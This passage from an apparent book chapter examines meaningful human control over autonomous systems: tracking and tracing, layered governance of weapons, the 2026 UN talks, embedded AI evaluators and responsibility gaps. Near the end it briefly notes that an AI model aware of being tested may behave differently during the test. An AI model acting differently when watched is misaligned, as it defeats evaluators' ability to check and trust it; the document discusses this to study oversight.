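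The storm barrier is where the account differs most from the usual idea of supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in control without being near the system or acting just before the outcome. That seems right for the barrier as long as conditions stay as the designers expected. If ferries later pass through the gap, a barrier that cannot detect them no longer tracks the relevant reasons. Tracing provides less protection against this than it should, because its wording includes people in the system's design history. An engineer who understood the barrier and retired twenty years ago would satisfy it, but might never hear about the ferries.

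The lending program could make excellent decisions and still not be under meaningful human control. But such control does not require people to understand every detail of how a system works. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unclear, because trials have established what the drugs do. Similarly, enough testing could let a bank's staff understand the program's capabilities and effects, even if nobody could explain each calculation.

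The hospital case exposes an uncertainty in the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should follow traffic rules set by public authority, and possibly not a driver's personal interpretation of them. By analogy, the bed program should follow medical priorities, so it fails. But they also discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and by that standard the bed program passes.

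Those who define meaningful human control as responsiveness to relevant human reasons accept that a system can be under such control and still serve bad ends. This is an advantage, because a commander who uses a weapon for such ends is plainly to blame and should not escape blame by claiming that the weapon was out of control. However, "relevant" then sometimes refers to the people who deploy a system and sometimes to the people whose reasons ought to count.

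### Reasons near and distant

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio partly address this by arranging reasons on a scale from near to distant. Suppose an automated car steers right. The nearest reason is the driver's intention to leave the motorway. More distant reasons are the driver's plan to go home, wish to get to bed early and general aim of doing well at work. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) writes that distant reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. A society's norms are at the distant end of the scale.

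Several people and institutions can therefore control one system at the same time. A car that takes its driver home by the route she chose, within the speed limit, responds to both her plan and a norm the legislature enacted. Neither the driver nor the legislature needs to control everything the car does. This also explains how people who never touch a system can have some control over it, a possibility that Horowitz and Scharre's components leave out.

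The scale does not determine which reasons should take priority when they conflict. If the driver is late and wants to speed, a car that prevents her from speeding responds to society's reasons rather than hers. Most people would accept that on an ordinary trip, but perhaps not if she were taking someone to hospital. An engineer needs an answer before writing the software, and it has to come from law or ethics.

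### Veluwenkamp's objection

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when people make mistakes. Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump for a patient she believes weighs 80 kilograms, but he weighs 50. A pump that tracks her motivating reason delivers an overdose, while one that tracks the normative reason responds to his actual weight and stops.

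Researchers who apply the theory have mostly interpreted reasons as intentions, plans and goals, which would permit the overdose. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory would not work for people if reasons were interpreted this way. An addict has motivating reasons for taking a drug, namely a craving and a belief that the drug will satisfy it, but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A theory of control over machines that borrows from theirs should also be about good reasons.

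He is probably right about what the theory requires, but his reading creates problems. The commander's unlawful attack would no longer count as tracking, since the commander had no good reason to order it. A machine could also track good reasons perfectly by overriding every mistaken instruction, and so leave people unable to direct it. The pump should stop, but it should also alert the nurse and let her correct the weight.

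Veluwenkamp also considers whose reasons a system tracks. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning the same for everyone. If these theories are right, a car that responds to the driver's reasons also responds to the designer's and the minister's, so tracking cannot help determine which of them is responsible for a crash. He concludes that anyone who expects tracking to play an important part in assigning responsibility has to reject those theories.

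A defender could instead give up that expectation. Tracking would then determine whether a system is under control, and tracing would identify who answers for it. This seems a small concession, because the tracing condition already refers to particular people and their roles.

### Power and blame

The account can also seem to imply that people with no power have control. Suppose a kind railway manager studies what the people of a remote village need and adjusts the trains accordingly. The villagers cannot vote, complain or withhold payment. The trains respond to their reasons, but the villagers control nothing, since the service would stop suiting them as soon as the manager lost interest.

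Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's general answer is that control need not be direct. Fischer and Ravizza's example of the learner driver supports this up to a point, because she guides the car without being able to change where it goes. But her steering produces the turn, just as the designers' work produces the storm barrier's behaviour, whereas the villagers contribute nothing comparable. The answer therefore works for people who build or operate a system, but not for people whose needs it merely serves.

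Calvert's version of the tracing condition partly closes the gap. It requires people who are knowledgeable and capable and who have "the ability to act", whereas the 2018 wording mentions only understanding. The retired engineer therefore no longer satisfies tracing for the storm barrier, because the stricter version requires someone who can change the barrier when the ferries arrive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a company cannot satisfy tracing just by naming an executive to take the blame, though critics may suspect that it could. Tracing, they say, requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and an official duty to take responsibility is not enough if the person lacks the training to fulfil it. Naming an ignorant executive would only hide a responsibility gap, a situation in which nobody can fairly answer for a harm.

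Their reply is convincing, but the formal condition is weaker than their explanation of it. An executive who has access to technical manuals but has never opened one is arguably still "in the position to understand" the system. A stricter test would examine what the person knows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a suitable list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous drone. It includes how accurate the drone is compared with weapons that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. A general who could not answer these questions would fail the stricter test, whatever their formal position.

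### From conditions to design requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted engineers to be able to design for meaningful human control, and their advice goes beyond software. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give such cars separate lanes. Designers also have to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do what the design requires, and may need to change the training or the driving licence if they are not.

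Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed "if–then" rules for weapons. The "if" part specifies the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part specifies the human control required. The rules might let a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles under supervision, but require a person to approve each attack on a building in a city. Such rules are easier to check than a general demand for meaningful control, although someone still has to justify each one.

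In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for AI systems in general:

- The system has explicit limits on where and how it may morally operate, and stays within them.
- People and machines have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities.
- Each action of the machine has an explicit link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

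Requiring ability and authority would exclude the executive who is there only to take the blame. The explicit limits would also have helped with the storm barrier, since ferries in the gap would have shown that it was operating outside those limits.

Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any kind of autonomous system. It combines nine principles drawn from research on weapons, driving, health care and related ideas about human control. They include tracking and tracing, the distinction between near and distant control, continued updating, the involvement of a broad range of stakeholders, and redundancy, which Calvert notes was not previously part of the theory.

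The framework has three levels, ordered by distance from the operation. The first level includes the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The second includes designers, trainers and the physical surroundings, and the third includes government, regulators and society. Control can improve on the first level as users and software learn from experience, or through deliberate changes made at the other two levels, such as a software update or a new law.

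Analysts apply the framework in five parts. The right-hand column shows what they might ask about a driverless shuttle bus.

| Part | Questions about the bus |
|---|---|
| Identify the sub-systems | Who makes, runs, supervises and regulates the bus, and who shares the road with it? |
| Describe near control | Who can stop the bus now, and how long does the video take to reach them? |
| Describe distant control | Who can change the route, the software or the law? |
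| Work out tracing | Does each of these people know the bus's limits, and what happens if the supervisor loses the connection? |
| Work out tracking | Whose reasons should the bus respond to, and how can anyone test that it does? |

The first four parts usefully map who can do what. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture and leaves the technical details outside the framework, although those details determine whether the bus stops for a child. A manufacturer could complete the whole diagram without evidence that the bus would stop. Hazard analysis could supply some of that evidence. An STPA team would turn "the bus must not hit pedestrians" into specific constraints on braking and sensing, which engineers could test.

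### The UN talks in 2026

Diplomats have moved away from the original phrase, though campaigners still use it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks in March that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key component of meaningful human control. This is close to the first half of the tracing condition. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft under discussion that month referred instead to "context appropriate human judgment and control".

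By August the draft contained several requirements that match the philosophical account. According to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), one paragraph required human judgement and control and listed practical measures to ensure them, and another required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post later reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that during the last 15 hours of talks, diplomats from the two countries also deleted wording about "predictable and reliable" operation.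 The Post relied on anonymous sources.

Losing the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable may matter more than losing human review. The experiments with approval requests showed that a hurried reviewer can miss most errors. Unless a weapon is predictable and reliable, nobody can demonstrate that it tracks anyone's reasons, even if a person approves every target.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that such a combination need not be a fixed device. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and these roles may change with the circumstances.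 People therefore cannot always tell in advance which combination will count as the weapon. This makes tracing difficult, because a commander would have to understand the capabilities of an arrangement that might form only during the attack.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

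The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2:00 the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the UN Secretary-General had wanted a legally binding agreement in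 2026. Løvold argues that states that are serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to seek rules outside the CCW. Such rules would bind only the states that accepted them, which might not include Russia or the United States.

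## Frameworks that join the technical, human and governance layers

A treaty, a commander's orders and a missile's guidance software can all limit the same attack. Lawyers, officers and engineers mostly study them separately, so each group may assume that another has dealt with a danger when none has. Several researchers have tried to combine every means of control over a system in one framework.

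### Three layers and three phases

In 2015 the cybersecurity researcher Jan van den Berg described cyberspace as three layers, one inside another. The innermost is the technical layer of devices and software. Around it is a socio-technical layer, where people use the technology for activities such as paying a bill. In the outer governance layer, institutions make rules for those activities. The term "socio-technical system" usually covers all three layers, so "human layer" is a less confusing name for the middle one.

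The layers help separate problems that occur together. If a customer types a password into a fake website and a thief empties the account, the bank's login software may have worked correctly. The mistake happened in the human layer, and the governance layer adds to the harm if no rule determines who bears the loss.

In 2021 Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum applied these layers to autonomous weapons. They thought most definitions of meaningful human control focused too narrowly on one operator and one machine. They divided each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's use, which gives nine blocks. They then looked for the instruments the Dutch armed forces already have in each block. The table applies their list to a guided missile fired from an aircraft at a ground target.

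| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mandate for the mission | Military staff follow the targeting process | The government evaluates the mission for parliament |
| Human | Commanders set rules of engagement and areas of operation | A forward air controller directs the use of the missile | The unit files a report, which goes to the public prosecutor |
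| Technical | A control status fixes how freely the weapon may fire | The missile corrects its own course | A damage assessment shows what the missile hit |

The mandate describes the mission's tasks but does not mention particular weapons. Commanders use it to write rules of engagement, which specify when their personnel may use force. These rules limit the control status that anyone can give the weapon. People in all three layers have narrowed what the missile may do by the time the aircraft takes off.

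During the mission, staff use the targeting process to turn the commander's aims into attacks. They list targets and work out which weapons would suit them. The commander then decides, and the staff plan the attack, carry it out and assess the result. A forward air controller, who directs aircraft against targets on the ground, can keep tighter or looser control over the release of the weapon. Once a missile is in flight, only its own feedback loop can correct its course. Most weapons have no such loop, so their course can't be changed after launch.

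Afterwards, the damage assessment covers the intended effect and any other harm. The unit has to report each use of a weapon, and the military police pass the report to the prosecutor. In its evaluation, the government tells parliament how often the forces used their weapons and under which rules. The government sometimes orders an optional second review five years after the mission.

Each block depends on others. If the damage assessment is wrong, the unit's report will probably be wrong too, and the prosecutor and parliament will judge an attack that did not happen as described. Lessons should also feed back into the start of the process. Verdiesen and colleagues found that this feedback works better in the two lower layers, where commanders can change the rules of engagement after reading the reports. It often fails in the governance layer, because a national government reviews the mission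 but the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

A full table also does not show that the instruments work. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosion killed dozens of civilians. The Netherlands had ways to report and review an attack, but its government did not publicly acknowledge its role until November 2019, more than four years later.

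### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen and colleagues use the layers to distinguish three reasons why a weapon's actions may go unexplained. A technical gap exists if no one can retrieve the machine's records. A human gap exists if an expert could read the records but the operators lack the skill or motivation. A governance gap exists if the operators could explain the attack but no institution requires them to. An institution that required explanations would also protect people in the lower ranks, who might otherwise take the blame for their superiors' decisions.

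The distinction is useful because each gap needs a different remedy. A flight recorder would close the technical gap but would not help operators who cannot interpret the recording. Training those operators would achieve little if nobody asked them for an explanation.

If the air force replaced the missile with a drone that searches an area for several hours and attacks any vehicle that matches its criteria, people would still choose the goal. The drone would choose only the means, which Verdiesen and colleagues call executive autonomy. The instruments before and after the attack could stay much the same, but two blocks during the attack would become a problem.

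The first gap is in human control during the attack, since the drone does not wait for a forward air controller. For fully autonomous weapons, this gap follows from the definition that Verdiesen and colleagues adopt from two Dutch advisory bodies, which covers weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The gap is real, but it could have been identified without a survey. For weapons that a person can still stop, whether the gap exists depends on whether that person has the time and information to act, and the Tempe crash shows that they may not.

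The other block is governance during the attack. Verdiesen and colleagues found no process in the academic literature for overseeing a weapon while it is in use, so they left this block empty. For Dutch practice, they filled it with the targeting process, but added that the armed forces run that process themselves and that no independent institution monitors it. They also list the targeting process among the controls that apply before an attack. Whether the block is empty in practice depends on whether governance requires independent oversight.

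This matters most for the later blocks. Without an outside observer, a prosecutor or parliament has to rely largely on information from the people whose conduct is in question.

### Outsiders who supervise during operation

Some civilian industries fill this block. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, read its logs and watch the control room. They cannot give orders to the operators, but they report to the Commission, which can shut a reactor down. In March 1987 the Commission shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty over at least five months. The plant had resident inspectors throughout, but their presence was not enough to stop the sleeping sooner.

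American regulators have also long stationed examiners at the largest banks. Examiners can inspect records and question staff, and their agencies can order a bank to end a dangerous practice or remove its managers. These powers help only if the agencies use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the bank's problems, but the regulators had not made it fix them in time.

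AI companies have begun a voluntary version of this. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with such access can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees.

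The case for embedded evaluators resembles the case for resident inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for problems that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

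METR's reports of 5 November show both the value of this access and its limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on matters such as computing power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

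Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it could remove any information from these reports that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

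| Supervisor | What they can see | What they can stop | Who can end their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector | The plant, its logs and its staff at work | Nothing directly, but their agency can shut the reactor down | The government |
| Bank examiner | The bank's records and staff | Nothing directly, but their agency can forbid a practice | The government |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Nothing, but they can publish their conclusions | Anthropic |

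Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervision as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is correct, and secrecy makes it more important. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but they give the full version to an agency that can act on it. The public receives an edited version of METR's findings and cannot give Anthropic orders. Even so, METR told the public that it disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's report alone.

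The civilian examples show that outsiders can supervise a system while it operates, but they have less time to intervene when the system is a weapon. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector who notices an unsafe practice this month may still prevent an accident next year. A missile's flight lasts only seconds or minutes. An independent observer could watch the targeting process over a campaign and halt a pattern of unlawful attacks, but could hardly halt a single attack. A drone that searches for hours falls in between, if someone can still call it back.

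### Control as setting and achieving goals

Verdiesen and colleagues define control separately for each layer. In the technical layer, it is a feedback loop; in the human layer, it is the power to make another party act; and in the governance layer, it is supervision by institutions. Chin and colleagues use one definition for every party, from a thermostat's owner to a government. They say a party has control if it can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them.

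In this framework, an "entity" sets a goal, and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. One party can be both. The US government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, and parts of the government also belonged to the system that achieved it, which involved up to 400,000 workers. A thermostat is only a system, because someone else chooses the temperature.

An entity needs four things to be in control. Chin and colleagues explain several of them with a delivery company and its drivers.

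The company must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. If snow closes a road, the company may send the parcels by rail or decide that delivery is no longer worth the cost. Chin and colleagues rank goals from ideals down through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones, such as loading a truck. A goal's rank depends on whose point of view is taken, so hiring one driver is routine for the company but may be a major decision for the driver.

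The company also needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The company can't steer each truck, so it intervenes mainly through rules and bonuses that influence drivers' choices.

Requisite variety is the third requirement. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (everything a system could do) from effective variety (what it will do). A driver who finds a road closed might take a detour, wait, pass the parcels to a colleague or return to the depot. If the company allows only waiting, the driver has four possible responses but will use one. Ashby's law applies to effective variety, so a well-equipped organisation can still lack variety because of its own rules.

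Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole, and with one another where the parts interact. Goals that don't affect the work, such as a driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings, are no threat to the company, but a driver who wants to finish early may skip distant customers.

The last two requirements often conflict. A rule that makes drivers wait stops them from using a detour as an excuse to visit friends, but it also stops useful detours. Chin and colleagues conclude that a company often cannot have as much variety and as much alignment as it would like. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who describes a "control paradox" in which an organisation must give up some control over details to keep control over its larger goals. Live traffic information avoids the conflict because it gives drivers more good responses without giving them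 any new reason to misuse their freedom.

### Controlling a system for someone else

The definition is harder to apply when one person controls a system to achieve another's goals. For example, a crane operator lifts steel beams to wherever the site manager wants them. The operator works the levers, watches the load and knows how it swings in the wind. Most people would say the operator controls the crane, even though the manager sets the goal.

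Chin and colleagues can deal with this by separating control in general from control of a particular goal. In their notation, f(g, s) is "yes" if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control in general if it adopts only pairs of goals and systems for which f(g, s) is "yes". It is in control of a particular goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) is "yes", even if the goal came from elsewhere. The operator is therefore in control of getting a beam to the fourth floor, despite not having chosen that floor.

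By the same test, the manager is also in control of that goal, because the manager has a crane and a competent operator available. Both answers are reasonable, and Chin and colleagues stress that people should always ask who is in control and at what level. But the function does not record that the manager needs the operator's cooperation to get the beam to the fourth floor, while the operator could lift it there without the manager.

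A thief who takes the crane at night creates a more serious difficulty. If the thief can operate it well and reliably loads beams onto a lorry, all four requirements are met. This result is sensible, because the thief does control the crane. But the definition then cannot explain what is wrong, which is that the thief had no right to set the goal.

### What each framework means by a layer

Frameworks that look similar can use layers for different purposes. The table compares the research in this chapter with Rasmussen's and Leveson's hierarchies and with the scale of near and distant reasons.

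| Framework | What a layer is | What passes between layers | What counts as losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine blocks | A part of the system, which a particular discipline usually studies | Limits on use, and records of what happened | A block has no working mechanism, so people cannot fully account for what happened |
| Rasmussen and Leveson | A level of authority | Rules or constraints downwards, reports upwards | No level enforces a necessary constraint |
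| Near and distant reasons | How far a reason is from the action | Distant reasons shape plans, which shape immediate intentions | The system stops responding to the relevant reasons |
| Chin and colleagues | The level of a goal | Sub-goals and incentives downwards, information upwards | Someone can no longer set attainable goals or reliably achieve them |

These differences can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose a drone lawfully destroys the vehicle its commander wanted destroyed, but keeps no record of how it chose the target. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the commander was in control, as long as the drone reliably destroys what its commander wants destroyed. An analyst who follows Leveson would find that the attack broke no constraint but would object to the missing feedback. Under the nine-block framework, the missing record is itself a failure, because nobody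 can explain the attack without it.

Suppose the drone keeps excellent records but hits a school bus. The commander has failed to achieve the goal, the drone has failed to respond to a decisive reason not to strike, and nothing has enforced the most important constraint. A nine-block chart could still show an instrument in every block, unless somebody had tested whether the feedback in the technical layer worked. The chart is therefore good for finding missing institutions, but it must be combined with a hazard analysis to show whether a weapon is safe to use.

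### Translating between engineering and governance

Engineering ideas about sensing, such as observability, apply well to institutions. A regulator who sees only a company's summary cannot tell apart two situations that produce the same summary, however carefully they read it. Resident inspectors help because they give the regulator information that the company did not write.

The theory of variety also applies to action. An agency that can only send a letter or close a bank has two responses to hundreds of possible problems. It will probably send a letter about most of them, including some that need a stronger response. Intermediate powers, such as ordering a bank to hold more capital, give the agency a way to deal with those problems.

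Delay also has much the same effect in institutions as in machines. If military units rotate every six months, a review that appears five years after a mission arrives ten rotations later, when most of the people and some of the weapons have changed. As with any delayed feedback, the remedy is either faster reports or more cautious reforms. Unlike machines, however, courts and parliaments sometimes slow a decision down on purpose to give people time to object, and removing all the delay would remove that protection.

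The translation starts to fail when people disagree about the goal, which a control loop takes as given. States with different aims may agree on a mission's mandate only because each can interpret it in its own way. Chin and colleagues allow for groups that set goals by negotiation. But they treat goal-setting as something a group can do well or badly, whereas in a democracy the side that loses a vote is entitled to keep arguing. A parliament reviewing a mission may ask both whether it achieved its goal and whether the goal was ever a good one.

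Control fails differently when the controlled party responds strategically. At the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet, which made its debts look smaller in its published accounts. More frequent reports, which an engineer might suggest, would have helped, but a bank can anticipate a reading and prepare for it, unlike a boiler. When the controlled party knows the schedule, the regulator has to vary it or check something that the party cannot easily rearrange.

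This division does not exactly match the boundary between machines and people. Apollo Research includes "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished AI model, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Testing this part of the technical layer therefore raises the same problem as examining a bank whose staff know when the examiners are coming.

The duty to justify has no engineering equivalent. After the missile strike, the damage assessment and the unit's report may describe the same crater. The assessment is feedback in the engineer's sense, because the commander uses it to decide whether to attack again. The report goes to a prosecutor, who can ask whether the attack was lawful. An officer may therefore have to justify a strike that hit exactly what the commander intended, even though a controller would have no error left to correct.

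## Who is in control when many parties act

After an accident involving many people and companies, investigators first have to decide whom to question and about what, whereas a prosecutor reviewing a missile strike at least knows which unit to ask.

### Three questions after an accident

Inquiries often treat three questions as one: who caused the outcome, who could have changed it, and who should answer for it. At Three Mile Island, each question has a different answer. The operators caused the damage most directly, by cutting back the cooling water. The reactor's manufacturer could perhaps have prevented it most easily, by sending out the warning its engineer had proposed. The utility held the operating licence, so it had to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regardless of who made the mistake.

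The ability to change an outcome is closest to what engineers mean by control. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that the people held accountable for an outcome should be those who contributed to it. Otherwise, the prospect of being held accountable gives nobody a useful reason to act differently.

### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson had named the main obstacle, the "problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). As an argument, it has four premises:

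1. People are responsible for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. An act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it.
3. In a large organisation, the harm would often have happened without any one person's contribution, and most people know only part of what is going on.
4. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

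If these are all true, a disaster may have no one who is properly responsible for it.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the second premise as it stands. An official may say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses the official, it also excuses each possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other act had been enough to produce that outcome.

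He weakens the third premise by describing outcomes more precisely. No single person caused all the harm from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. It is enough that an executive should have known that strong pressure to finish quickly makes such lapses likely, even if the executive did not foresee which crew would skip which procedure.

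Thompson accepts that the individual faults leave something unaccounted for, because the damage can exceed what they seem to add up to. But harm can far exceed fault outside organisations too, as when a driver looks away for two seconds and kills someone.

Some inquiries do not try to identify the individuals responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that naming bad actors would have broken up the commission. It reported that "information was not shared", but a reformer cannot tell from that wording whose job needs to change. The commission on the oil spill had more independent experts and fewer politicians, and it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. An inquiry can establish who did what without deciding whom to punish, and witnesses may speak more freely if it leaves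 punishment to others.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think that theorists have been too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible. In later work, they distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. There is a void if none of the people whose actions led to an outcome is responsible for it. Responsibility is fragmented if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

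For example, the three members of a plant's board vote separately on three safety questions, and the plant restarts if a majority answers yes to each.

| Member | Are the valves safe? | Is the crew trained? | Is backup power ready? | Own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Do not restart |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Do not restart |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | Do not restart |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restart |

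The plant restarts although all three members voted honestly and each thinks it should not. Any of them could have stopped it by changing one yes to a no, so each was a cause of the restart. If the crew turns out to be untrained, Ana and Carla have to explain the finding about the crew, while Ana and Ben have to explain the one about the valves.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports Braham and van Hees's result that a procedure for group decisions of this kind can avoid both voids and fragmentation of responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. An organisation that wants several people's judgement therefore has to accept some voids or fragmentation.

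### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that continue to learn after they leave the factory. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a choice between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. The operator therefore answers for its use as long as it behaves that way, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
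3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it acts too fast or has better information than the operator.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Better records could close some of the accountability gaps in the use of weapons, but they would not help where nobody had enough control.

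One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this wait, but it could have programmed the lift to collect anyone who had waited five minutes, whatever else the lift learned. Engineers can often constrain behaviour that they cannot predict in detail, so the third premise does not establish that they lack control.

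Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because a known failure rate does not guarantee that a machine will be free of errors. That standard is too demanding. A brake manufacturer controls how many of its brakes fail, even though it cannot predict which ones will.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine or organisation does, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if nobody was at fault, the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting. If somebody was at fault earlier, that person is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is (the tracing condition rests on the same reasoning). Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, list designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for such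 blame.

They think the real problem is a "control gap", which arises when a machine can affect the world but can't respond to moral reasons as it should. A delivery robot strong enough to knock down a child but unable to recognise one has such a gap. People have a duty to close the gap, or reduce the risk to an acceptable level, before anyone is hurt. This is a more useful aim than finding someone to blame later. But indirect blame must still fall on particular people, and when there are many candidates, the problem of many hands returns.

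Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), treats that long list as the normal situation and argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. For Kiener, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. With a self-driving lorry, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all be answerable.

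Kiener's account explains why "the computer did it" is a poor reply to grieving parents. But the account depends heavily on what "caused" means. A tester who ran every required test and missed a rare fault may or may not have caused a death, and the parents could receive many sincere explanations without learning whose decision mattered most.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, since people often face choices in which every option is bad. That may be reasonable for an unavoidable choice between two patients, but a company that had built a bad machine could use the same argument to avoid responsibility.

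### Blame on the nearest operator

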